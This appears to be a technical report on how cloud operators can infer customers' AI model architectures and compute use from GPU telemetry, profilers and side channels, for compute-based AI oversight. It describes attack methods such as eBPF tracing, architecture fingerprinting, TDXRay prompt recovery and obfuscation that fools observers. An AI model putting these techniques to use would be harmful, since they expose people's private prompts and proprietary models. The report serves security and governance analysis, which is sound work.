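On a managed platform, the customer submits a training job or a model, and the operator runs it on machines the customer never sees. The operator administers the driver, so it can get every NVML and DCGM reading and turn on a profiler.

On many platforms, the operator can look up the architecture instead of inferring it. If the customer picks a released model from a list, the operator knows which one. If the customer uploads a model for a standard serving engine, the upload normally includes a configuration file with the number of layers, the hidden dimension and the number of heads, because the engine needs them to load the weights. The operator would also know the settings that make memory readings hard to interpret, such as the weights' precision and the share of memory reserved for the KV cache.

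When a platform accepts a customer's own container, the operator has to infer more about the model, because it can start the container without knowing what is inside. The operator is in a similar position to one that offers managed Kubernetes on machines it administers.

### Tracing a customer's program from the host

The standard readings don't include a list of kernels. To get one, the operator has to attach a tracer or profiler to the customer's program, or use administrator rights to collect a hardware trace. *ProfInfer* is a recent example of how much a tracer can record without changing the program.

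Zou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *PROFINFER*, use eBPF, a Linux feature that lets an administrator run small, checked programs inside the operating system. Such a program can attach a probe to a function in another program, so that it runs every time that function starts or returns. The researchers attached probes to llama.cpp, an open-source engine for running language models, at several levels:

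- A probe on the function that runs each forward pass records its batch size and duration.
- Another shows which processor is doing the work.
- A third runs for every operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and reads the operation's type, name and dimensions.
- For mixture-of-experts models, a further probe reads which experts the model has chosen.

The third probe provides nearly everything that the matrix-shape method tries to infer from hardware counters. A trace of Llama 3.2 1B, for example, shows vectors expanding from length 2,048, the model's hidden dimension, to 8,192, its feed-forward width, and then shrinking back. One operation's name identifies it as the output of the first layer's feed-forward block. The probes also record which earlier results each operation uses, so an analysis program can reconstruct the whole network.

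The reconstructions were detailed enough to distinguish model families. Compared with Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B has an extra addition after each of the three multiplications that produce queries, keys and values, and Gemma 2 2B has six more operations in its attention block. Full tracing slowed text generation by at most 4%.

Zou and colleagues tested only small circuit boards with mobile and embedded processors, not NVIDIA's data center GPUs. Their probes supported CPUs, one type of neural processor and GPUs that use OpenCL, an alternative to NVIDIA's CUDA. The probes would need adapting for other engines, such as vLLM. They also run on the CPU, so on one GPU they recorded when the program submitted each operation rather than when it ran. To get the actual durations, the researchers had to switch on the engine's built-in profiler. This limitation wouldn't matter to an observer who wants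 the architecture, because the dimensions are already known at submission.

This kind of tracing comes close to reading the customer's code. The operation names that the probe collects come from the source code, and whoever writes the probe has to know which function to watch and how the program arranges its data in memory. Zou and colleagues could look this up because llama.cpp is open source, but for a customer's private engine, the operator would have to study the program first.

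The probe also copies data directly from the program's memory. It follows an address to a tensor's record, which contains the tensor's dimensions and the address of its contents. When the model runs on the CPU, those contents are the weights and intermediate results, and a slightly different probe could copy them too. In that case, a promise not to read weights would depend on the operator's restraint, because the tracer has the access needed to read them.

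NVIDIA's profilers interfere less with the customer's data, since they record kernels and counters rather than a program's variables. The R610 permission to trace the whole GPU suggests that an administrator can also record activity at the hardware level, but NVIDIA's description of it doesn't list what the trace contains.

The operator can use these methods only if it administers the operating system that runs the customer's program. A probe on a cloud host can't attach to a function inside a virtual machine, because the virtual machine has its own operating system. This limit doesn't apply to containers on machines the operator runs.

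### Access by type of service

The table combines these findings. It assumes NVIDIA GPUs without confidential computing, a form of hardware protection that limits what the operator can read. The entries have these meanings:

- **Routine:** ordinary monitoring by the operator can provide the reading without the customer's help.
- **Some servers:** the management controller can provide it on at least some recent hardware. Elsewhere, the operator needs an agent.
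- **Switch on:** the operator has the necessary access but has to enable extra collection.
- **Customer's help:** the customer has to install or accept software.

| Service | Power | Memory used | GPU utilization | Tensor activity | Kernel trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine with a whole GPU | Routine | Some servers | Probably some servers | Probably some servers | Customer's help |
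| Bare-metal server | Routine | Some servers | Probably some servers | Probably some servers | Customer's help |
| Virtual GPU | Routine, for the whole GPU | Routine | Routine | No field for each virtual GPU | Customer's help |
| Managed Kubernetes on operator-run machines | Routine | Routine | Routine | Switch on | Switch on |
| Managed training or serving platform | Routine | Routine | Routine | Switch on | Switch on |

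The entries describe what an operator can read, given who controls the driver and the operating system. How much of that data a company stores may vary widely, even among companies that sell the same kind of service. A customer can change the first two rows by installing an agent for its own dashboards. The operator then receives memory used and utilization as regularly as it would on a managed platform.

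## How much do routine readings reveal on their own?

On some services, an operator can see memory use, power and utilization without the customer's help. Several research groups have tried to recognize jobs from such readings without kernel records. Their classifiers usually picked the right label from a fixed list, which is much easier than measuring the size of an unfamiliar model. An operator can count how much computation a customer has used without identifying the job or knowing the model's size.

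### Architecture families on small boards

Patwari, Hafiz and colleagues, in *DNN Model Architecture Fingerprinting Attack on CPU-GPU Edge Devices*, worked with the Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for running neural networks outside data centers. The board comes with a monitoring tool that any user can run, which reports the total memory in use and the load on each CPU core and the GPU. By default the tool takes these readings once a second, but the researchers ran it as fast as it would go, about once every 1.6 milliseconds, or about 600 times as often.

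The targets were image classifiers from eight families: AlexNet, DenseNet, Inception, MobileNet, ResNet, ShuffleNet, SqueezeNet and VGG. Each program loaded an image and a model, then classified the image. Patwari and colleagues recorded 400 runs per family, trained a classifier on 80% of them and tested it on the rest. They used the middle eight seconds of each run because accuracy dropped sharply with less than three seconds of data.

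A second test used variants that were missing from the training data. The classifier had seen ResNet18, ResNet50 and ResNet152, for example, and had to assign ResNet34 and ResNet101 to the ResNet family. Only five of the eight families had such extra variants. The researchers then repeated both tests on two more powerful boards, with a new classifier for each:

| Board | Accuracy on known variants | Accuracy on new variants |
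|---|---|---|
| Jetson Nano | 99% | 87.2% |
| Jetson Xavier NX | 98.5% | 79.8% |
| Jetson TX2 | 98.9% | 95.6% |

Memory was the most useful reading. On the Nano, memory alone gave over 98% accuracy on known variants, compared with 94.2% for GPU load alone and 89.2% for CPU load alone. The CPU and GPU share one memory on these boards, so the reading covers everything the program loads.

The classifier reached 99% without using the amount of memory, the number that depends most directly on a model's size. The operating system also takes up memory, and how much can vary, so Patwari and colleagues rescaled each run's readings to lie between 0 and 1. This kept the shape of the curve but not its height. The classifier therefore could not distinguish two models whose memory use rose and fell in the same pattern, even if one needed ten times as much memory as the other.

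Other programs easily disturb the shape of the curve. When an encryption program ran alongside the model and processed 10 MB of text, accuracy on known variants fell to 86.4%. With 100 MB, it fell to 16.9%, close to the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight families. This interference is less of a problem for an operator when one customer has a GPU to itself. But a serving engine that reserves most of the GPU's memory at startup would flatten the curve for any model.

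Accuracy also fell when the researchers adapted the networks to smaller images with ten possible labels. The original classifier then recognized 71.7% of the known variants and misclassified every AlexNet run. EZClone, which used kernel profiles, lost no accuracy when its targets changed from 1,000 labels to ten.

### Twenty-six labels on a research cluster

*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) provides monitoring logs from a research cluster whose GPU machines each have two NVIDIA V100s. The logs include 3,430 labeled jobs, which the researchers produced by training well-known networks. Each record contains seven readings, taken about nine times a second: GPU utilization, memory utilization, free memory, used memory, chip temperature, memory temperature, and power.

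A class in this dataset is a named version of a network. The jobs come from ten families, but they have 26 different labels:

| Family | Kind of data | Versions with their own label |
|---|---|---|
| VGG | Images | 3 |
| Inception | Images | 2 |
| ResNet | Images | 6 |
| U-Net | Images | 9 |
| BERT | Text | 1 |
| DistilBERT | Text | 1 |
| DimeNet, SchNet, PNA, NNConv | Graphs, such as molecules | 1 each |

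VGG16 and VGG19 are separate classes here, whereas Patwari and colleagues would have accepted "VGG" for both. No class has more than 243 jobs, so always guessing the most common label would be right for about 7% of the jobs.

Tang and colleagues gave their classifiers one minute of each record. The best classifier, a random forest, scored 93% using a minute from the middle of the job. Its input was 28 numbers describing how much each reading varied and how the readings rose and fell together. No classifier scored above about 83% on the first minute of each job. The researchers suggest this is because programs spend that minute loading and preparing data, which looks much the same for every network.

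Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, raised the accuracy to just over 95% by using the whole record. They divided each record into 100 or 1,000 windows and kept the average or the standard deviation of each reading in each window. Short extracts gave at most 90% in the same study. However, to use the whole record, an operator would have to wait until the job had finished.

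The 95% figure may also be too high for new jobs. Many jobs used several GPUs, so the 3,430 jobs produced 19,481 GPU records, each with its job's label. Weiss and colleagues split these records into training and test sets with the same mix of classes, but don't mention keeping all the records from a job in the same set. GPUs working on the same job often do nearly the same thing at the same time. If one GPU's record was in the training set and another's was in the test set, the classifier only had to match two records of the same job.

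### From the research cluster to frontier jobs

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that cloud operators help governments oversee AI by recognizing large training jobs and counting the computation they use. They cite the 95% result, which they describe as covering ten architectures, as evidence that recognition is feasible. But they give three reasons why it may not carry over to frontier jobs, meaning those that train or run the most advanced models:

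- The researchers mostly ran the labeled jobs themselves, so the software and data were probably more uniform than those of real customers.
- Such studies covered only a few hardware configurations and scales.
- Even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

The third problem is worse than it sounds because few jobs are frontier jobs. Suppose an operator runs 10,000 jobs, ten of which are frontier jobs it should report, and the classifier mislabels 5% of each kind. It would flag nine or ten of the frontier jobs and about 500 of the others, so only about 2% of its flags would be correct.

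Heim and colleagues suggest narrowing the candidates before classifying anything. Few customers rent tens of thousands of connected AI chips, and the operator knows from its billing records who they are. It could ask those customers what they are running, compare the answers with a classifier's output and investigate doubtful cases. Heim and colleagues expected frontier training in 2024 to show fairly constant utilization, characteristic traffic between machines and little traffic to the internet. Commercial operators indicated in six interviews that they often collect this kind of data already.

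The MIT dataset also lacks much of what an operator would now want to recognize. All its labeled jobs were training jobs, so the classifiers never had to separate training from inference. Its largest language model was BERT, whose bigger version has about 340 million parameters, less than a twentieth as many as Llama 3.1 8B. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine standard readings taken once a second to separate training from other work, with 98.2% accuracy on their own test set.

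### Power, model size and sharding

Power is the reading most widely available to operators, and recent measurements show how it depends on a language model's size. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) took power readings ten times a second during 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 serving runs on four types of NVIDIA GPU, including the H100, and noted the model and settings for each run.

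Larger models generally drew more power, but so did larger batches and longer texts. All three effects weakened as the GPU approached its power limit, where extra work made the job take longer but barely changed the power draw. An operator who saw an H100 running close to its 700-watt limit would know that the GPU was busy but could tell little about the model's size.

For serving, Wang and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts power from the model and its workload. In simplified form:

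power per GPU = idle power + power range × σ(load index)

load index = constant + a × log(active parameters per GPU) + b × log(running requests) + c × log(text length)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for each token. The full formula also includes a term for running requests and adjusts for numerical precision and clock speed. Over the 253 runs used to fit it, the median error in average power was 2.7%.

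The formula is much less useful for inferring a model's size from its power draw. One power reading gives one value of the load index, and a small model with many users can have the same value as a large model with few. To tell them apart, the operator would need to know how many requests were running and how long they were. An operator may have a log of this on a managed serving platform, but normally has no such log when renting out a whole GPU.

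This gets worse as the curve flattens. If a GPU is using half of its power range, a 3% error in the power above idle shifts the load index by 0.06. At 90% of the range, the same error shifts it by 0.3. The error in the logarithm of the model's size is therefore five times as large at 90% of the range as at half.

Sharding affects power because it changes the number of active parameters per GPU. Under the formula, a model with 32 billion parameters on four GPUs draws as much power per GPU as a model with 8 billion on one, if the requests are the same. In practice, the larger model would draw slightly less per GPU, because the formula overestimated the power of models split by tensor parallelism, with median errors of 5.2–7.9%. A mixture-of-experts model also looks smaller than it is, because the formula counts only its active parameters.

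When GPUs split a model by tensor parallelism, their power draw rises and falls together. An operator with a separate power record for each GPU might therefore be able to tell which ones belong to the same job. This would help the operator count the job's GPUs but not determine how they divide the model, since GPUs that train separate copies also synchronize when they exchange gradients.

Power use over time reveals more about the kind of job than about the model. During fine-tuning, power repeats with each optimizer step and drops whenever the program saves its progress. During serving, Wang and colleagues found that when requests arrived affected the pattern more than any other factor, so the record largely reflects when the customer's users are active. These findings come from single machines, with four GPUs in the main fine-tuning runs and at most four in the serving runs. Training across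 many machines is left for future work.

### Recognizing a known model and measuring an unknown one

The classifiers in the Patwari and MIT studies chose a label from a list. If the label names a released model, an observer can look up its parameter count, which is exact if the label is right. This works even if the readings don't indicate the model's size, as long as they differ between the models on the list, which is why Patwari and colleagues could discard the amount of memory and still reach 99%.

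To measure an unknown model, the observer needs a relation between the readings and the model's size that holds for models nobody has recorded, and across batch sizes, numerical precisions and software versions. Differences in these settings are a source of error when measuring a model, though they can make it easier to recognize a known one. For example, if every VGG19 job in a dataset used the same unusual batch size, a classifier could learn to identify those jobs by their batch size.

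Like EZClone, these classifiers would label a customer's own design as one of the listed models, so the operator would look up the wrong parameter count.

Patwari and colleagues' test with new variants comes closer to the case of an unknown model, but the classifier had to name only the family. ResNet18 has 11.7 million parameters and ResNet152 has 60.2 million, so a correct answer still leaves a fivefold range in size. The range can be far wider for language models. The Llama 3 models run from 1.24 billion to 405.9 billion parameters, a factor of more than 300.

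An accuracy of 95% doesn't give a margin of error for the parameter count, because the other 5% could be confusions between VGG16 and VGG19, whose sizes differ by about 4%, or between networks of very different sizes.

A direct test would train an estimator on models of some sizes and try it on others, with varied batch sizes and precisions, and report the error in the estimated parameter count. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test in reverse. They left out each model size in turn and used the size to predict how much energy fine-tuning would take. The predictions were close. They found that energy per token rises with the number of active parameters, so an operator estimating size from an energy meter would still need to know how many tokens the job had processed.

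### Counting operations without knowing the model

An operator can estimate how much computation a customer has used without solving any of these problems. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting. The simplest version needs only billing data, the chip's rated speed and an assumption about how efficiently the customer uses it:

operations = number of GPUs × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

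Take a customer who rents 512 H100s for 30 days. The H100's rated peak at 16 bits is 989 trillion operations per second, or 989 teraFLOP/s. A share of 40% is realistic for a well-run training job, since Meta reported 38–43% for Llama 3.1 405B. The total is:

512 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 2,592,000 seconds = 5.25 × 10²³ operations

None of these numbers describes the model. To connect the total to a model, the operator can use a common approximation for training:

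operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The factor of 6 is the sum of 2 operations per parameter per token in the forward pass and 4 in the backward pass, which has twice as many matrix multiplications. Dividing the customer's total by 6 gives a product of parameters and tokens of 8.75 × 10²². The billing data therefore fit a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 10.9 trillion tokens and one with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.25 trillion tokens equally well.

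The result also depends on the assumed efficiency:

| Share of peak | Operations | Tokens for 8 billion parameters | Tokens for 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.6 × 10²³ | 5.5 trillion | 0.6 trillion |
| 40% | 5.25 × 10²³ | 10.9 trillion | 1.25 trillion |
| 60% | 7.9 × 10²³ | 16.4 trillion | 1.9 trillion |
| 100% | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 27.3 trillion | 3.1 trillion |

An operator that collects tensor activity data can replace part of this assumption with an imperfect measurement. Power draw distinguishes busy GPUs from idle ones, but Heim and colleagues point out that it does not rise in proportion to performance.

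The factor of 6 is an approximation too. It leaves out the attention scores, which add about 13% for Llama 3.1 8B with texts of 8,192 tokens if the software skips the scores it doesn't need. Recomputing all activations adds a second forward pass and raises the factor to 8. If the operator had measured the 5.25 × 10²³ operations on hardware during such a run, the model with 8 billion parameters would have processed 8.2 trillion tokens, not 10.9 trillion. For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula needs the active parameters. Qwen3 30B-A3B uses 3.4 billion per token, so with a factor of 6 the same computation would cover 25.7 trillion tokens. Using its full 30.5 billion parameters would wrongly give 2.9 trillion.

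### What a parameter count adds to a reporting rule

A compute-based reporting rule requires companies to report training runs that use more than a set number of operations. US Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, set the threshold at 10²⁶. The customer in the example stays far below it. Even at 100% of their 16-bit peak, 512 H100s can perform only 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 30 days, about one seventy-sixth of the threshold. The H100 is rated about twice as fast at 8 bits, which would raise the total to only about one thirty-eighth.

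The operator can therefore rule out a reportable run on these GPUs from its billing records alone, though the customer may have done other parts of the training elsewhere. A customer would need about 32,500 H100s to reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 40% of peak.

Knowing the parameter count would help the operator check what a customer declares, though it wouldn't change the total, because the runs with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters use the same number of operations. Suppose the customer reports training a model with 8 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens. By the formula, that takes 2.4 × 10²³ operations, less than half of the operator's estimate. The rest may have gone into failed runs, experiments or other models, or the estimate may be too high because the GPUs achieved only 18% of their peak. The gap doesn't prove that the declaration is false, but the operator can ask the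 customer to explain it.

Heim and colleagues treat the total as an upper limit for any single job, because a customer can divide the same GPUs among one large training run, several small ones and inference. Knowing the parameter count would not reveal the split, since the 5.25 × 10²³ operations could be one run of an 8-billion-parameter model over 10.9 trillion tokens or ten runs over 1.09 trillion each. Readings that show when jobs start and stop, and whether they are training jobs, would narrow the possibilities. A classifier that separates training from inference is therefore more useful for applying a compute threshold than one that identifies the architecture.

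## What keeps a customer's architecture confidential?

Proposals for overseeing AI through computing power often describe telemetry as privacy-preserving, because an operator can apply a compute threshold without reading a customer's weights, data or code. In many security papers, this kind of inference from telemetry would count as theft. Li and colleagues, who set out to prevent "neural architecture stealing", write that an architecture is valuable intellectual property and "should never be exposed".

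### What total memory and matrix shapes disclose

Suppose a customer has designed its own language model. A memory reading of 72 GB from the serving GPU puts only a loose upper limit on the model's size, and a competitor would gain almost nothing from it. But a kernel trace with matrix shapes gives the model's dimensions, which a competitor could use to build an untrained copy.

Neither a memory total nor a kernel trace contains weights, data or code, but a kernel trace can reveal the whole architecture, so the absence of those three things is a poor test of whether telemetry preserves privacy. The oversight proposals are right that reporting total memory preserves privacy, but by the same reasoning a kernel trace would too. The security papers' concern about matrix shapes is justified, though it would be an exaggeration to call a memory total stolen property. Their argument also depends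 on the model. A customer running Llama 3.1 8B has no secret architecture, though it may not want others to know which model it uses.

The two sides also assume different observers. Li and colleagues consider an ordinary user of the same machine and an attacker who has a device like the target's. Oversight proposals rely on the operator, whose contract with the customer can limit how it uses its readings. But some operators develop AI models themselves and so compete with their customers.

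### What confidential computing encrypts

Confidential computing uses hardware to protect a program from whoever runs the machine. NVIDIA introduced it for GPUs with the Hopper generation. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that the GPU has to work with a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the hypervisor can't read because an Intel or AMD processor encrypts it. Data sent to the GPU usually pass through a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the host can access but that holds only encrypted data.

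| Data | Protection |
|---|---|
| The virtual machine's CPU memory | Encrypted |
| Transfers between CPU and GPU | Encrypted |
| Traffic between eight Hopper GPUs in one server | Not encrypted |
| Traffic between Blackwell GPUs | Encrypted |
| Memory on the H100 | Access controls, but no encryption |

Data in the H100's memory is unencrypted because the GPU's kernels have to compute on it. The RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell GPU with separate memory chips, encrypts traffic to its memory, according to NVIDIA's release notes (2025). The release they describe supported only one Blackwell GPU per confidential virtual machine, although the white paper describes up to eight.

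Before handing over a model, the customer can ask for attestation, which is signed evidence that the hardware is genuine and correctly configured. In NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, the model stays encrypted until this check succeeds. The operator can still switch the machine off, but under NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, it is not trusted with unencrypted weights, keys or decrypted memory. The protection described there does not cover side channels or physical attacks.

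### Counters and profilers in confidential mode

NVIDIA disables the GPU's performance counters in full confidential mode because, as Nertney and Mandakolathur write, someone could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. Developers can use a separate mode, CC-DevTools, which keeps the encryption but enables the counters. A GPU in that mode fails attestation, so a customer who checks attestation would notice if an operator had switched to it.

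NVIDIA's documents disagree about how useful the developer mode is. The white paper presents it as a way to profile applications, but *Known Issues* for the profiler that Wave uses rules out profiling in any confidential mode. An NVIDIA operations guide (2025) adds that firewalls block Nsight Systems, another NVIDIA profiler. Even the customer's own program can't time its work accurately with CUDA's standard timing function.

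The operator loses other readings too. The guide tells operators not to install the GPU driver on the host, and the white paper limits the management controller to anonymous information about the card's health. The white paper doesn't say whether this includes memory use. Without tensor activity readings, an operator has to estimate a customer's computation from billed hours and an assumed efficiency.

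### What the host can still observe

The host assigns the GPUs, so it knows how many the customer has and for how long. It can also measure their power use with external meters that GPU settings can't switch off.

Transfers may disclose more, because NVIDIA's encryption method, AES-GCM, hides a message's contents but not its length. Loading Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits sends 16.1 GB to the GPU, and the encrypted model file takes about the same space on the operator's storage. The operator could learn from either size how many bytes the weights take, even if the serving engine then reserves the rest of the GPU's memory. The operator would still not know the precision, and a customer could pad the file.

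The timing of transfers could also hint at a model's size. If the CPU and GPU exchange a small message for every generated token, the host could measure the interval between forward passes. With few users and one GPU, a pass of 4.5 milliseconds on an H100 would suggest about 15 GB of weights. This figure is only a calculation, and changes in the batch or delays on the CPU would make a real estimate less accurate.

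*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) examines how data move between an H100 and a confidential virtual machine. Encryption makes it harder to reconstruct a model by tapping the connection, as the hypothetical attacker in DeepSniffer would. But the driver sends requests to the GPU's control processor through a queue, and the paper's slides report that only the requests are encrypted. The queue's own records, such as its current read and write positions, are not. That processor handles setup and resource management, so the records reveal far less than a kernel trace would.

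### TDXRay

Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues show in *TDXRay* how much a determined host can learn about the CPU side. They studied virtual machines protected by Intel TDX, one of the technologies that NVIDIA's confidential mode relies on. The host can't read the virtual machine's memory, but it still manages that memory and shares the processor's caches with the virtual machine.

TDXRay uses both facts to record memory accesses in detail without any change to the customer's software. The host temporarily blocks pages of memory, and the processor notifies it whenever the virtual machine needs a blocked page, which gives the host an ordered list of the pages used. Three further methods show whether a particular 64-byte piece of memory is in the cache.

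Hornetz and colleagues used this record to recover what users had typed into language models. Software usually splits text into tokens on the CPU, and which memory it reads while doing so depends on the words. Prompts recovered from a single trace had an average similarity score of 91.5% for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3. The tests covered three generations of Intel server processors. They used one virtual CPU and fixed clock speeds, so a busy server would probably give noisier traces.

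This attack recovers prompts, not architectures, and it doesn't observe the GPU. It could matter for architectures because the CPU also runs the code that launches each layer. Hong and colleagues counted layers by watching this kind of code in an unprotected program, and a host with page and cache traces might be able to do the same to a program in a confidential virtual machine. CUDA graphs would make this harder, since a single call can launch all the layers. An operator would have to set up such an attack deliberately, because ordinary monitoring doesn't block access to a customer's memory pages.

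Intel's security guarantees for TDX exclude side channels of this kind. Hornetz and colleagues built a tokenizer whose memory accesses don't depend on the text, with a slowdown they consider acceptable. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, finds in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology makes attacks by the host more difficult but has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications.

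Estimates differ on how much confidential computing slows inference. NVIDIA reports up to 98% of normal performance, which is a vendor's best case. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) puts the added latency at roughly 10–20% and says that most inference therefore runs without confidential computing.

### Other protections and the threats they address

Partitioning a GPU protects customers from one another, though Gu and colleagues mention research that found flaws in the isolation of Multi-Instance GPU. It doesn't protect customers from the operator, and NVIDIA's confidential mode doesn't support partitioning, so a customer with a small model has to rent a whole GPU to get both kinds of protection.

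Restricting performance counters to administrators also mainly protects against other users, and it does so incompletely. The co-tenant that Li and colleagues describe gets around the restriction by installing an older driver, and spy programs that rely on timing don't need the counters.

#### Altering the computation

Li and colleagues' tool, NeurObfuscator, changes the network so that its kernel trace suggests a different architecture while its answers stay the same. For example, it can split a layer into smaller ones, duplicate some of a layer's outputs, add a layer whose weights are all zero, or stop the compiler from fusing certain operations. A search program looks for the combination of eight such changes that misleads an observer most without exceeding a time limit set by the customer.

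Obfuscating ResNet-18 slowed it by 2% and left an observer's predicted layer sequence 44 corrections away from the true one, more than two per layer. In another example, obfuscation made a convolution with 64 input and 128 output channels look like one with 207 and 93. Both results are for image networks.

Disguising language models could add more overhead because their layers are so large. Padding the feed-forward width of Llama 3.1 8B from 14,336 to 16,384 would add 805 million parameters, 10% of the model's size. Generating text for a few users would also be about 10% slower, because the GPU would have to read the extra weights.

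Li and colleagues designed the tool to protect against co-tenants and people with a similar device, but a false trace would also mislead an operator that had only the trace. The false trace would not help if the operator could read the model's configuration file. It also would not hide computation from an operator that counts operations, because the GPU performs the extra operations.

#### Altering the memory layout

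CloakLM addresses a different threat, an attacker who copies raw GPU memory. Serving software usually stores weights in large, contiguous regions, so the attacker can infer where each layer begins, its shape and the values it contains. CloakLM shuffles the weights within and between layers and scatters them over physical memory. It also regulates traffic between the CPU and the GPU to slow copying. The memory still appears in its normal order to the customer's program, and Jain and colleagues report nearly normal speed for Llama and Qwen models in vLLM.

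Jain and colleagues consider attacks from another machine on the same network, another customer's GPU on the same connection, and someone with physical access to the hardware. An operator could have that physical access. But they don't claim to stop anyone who controls the host's operating system, hypervisor or firmware, and the operator controls the hypervisor when it rents out virtual machines. They describe the aim as making theft more expensive rather than impossible. CloakLM also leaves the kernels unchanged, so a profiler would still show the true matrix shapes, and the job's total memory would reveal as much as before.

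| Protection | Against a co-tenant | Against the operator |
|---|---|---|
| GPU partitioning | Reduces shared resources | None |
| Counter restrictions | Block counters but not timing | None if the operator is the administrator |
| NeurObfuscator | Misleads an observer with a kernel trace | The same, unless the operator can read the configuration |
| CloakLM | Scrambles copied memory | Helps against physical access, but not against control of the hypervisor |
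| Confidential computing | Blocks counters and gives the customer a whole GPU | Blocks memory reads and counters, but not power or timing |

### Coarse readings and limits on size

An operator could also protect customers by collecting less data, for example by storing only an hourly average of memory use. If a serving engine spent a minute at 16 GB before jumping to 72 GB, that minute would lower the hour's average by only 0.9 GB, and the step that revealed the size of the weights would be hard to find. The operator could still roughly estimate the customer's computation from billing records and average power. But it would lose the detail it needs to recognize jobs, since Rahman and Tajdari's classifier used readings taken every second to separate training from other work.

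Another compromise is to collect detailed data but report only a bound, such as "at most 20 billion parameters". Wave checks claims of this kind. A regulator wouldn't learn the customer's hidden dimension from such a report, but whoever ran the profiler could work it out from the detailed data.

A program inside the customer's confidential virtual machine could avoid this by reading the model's configuration and releasing only the bound. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes a similar arrangement for protecting models, though not for reporting their size. The parties agree on signed software and use attestation to check that this software is running, without having to see all of each other's code. The regulator would also need some assurance that the program had examined the model the customer actually runs.

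A bound is less useful for checking a declaration. If the customer declares 8 billion parameters and the report gives an upper bound of 20 billion, the true number could still be 19 billion. Tighter bounds would make the check more precise but reveal more about the model. If a model could have anywhere from 1 billion to 1 trillion parameters, five well-chosen yes-or-no questions would narrow its size to a range whose top is about 24% above its bottom. A regulator that wanted to keep exact sizes confidential would therefore have to fix a few thresholds in advance and ask about no others.
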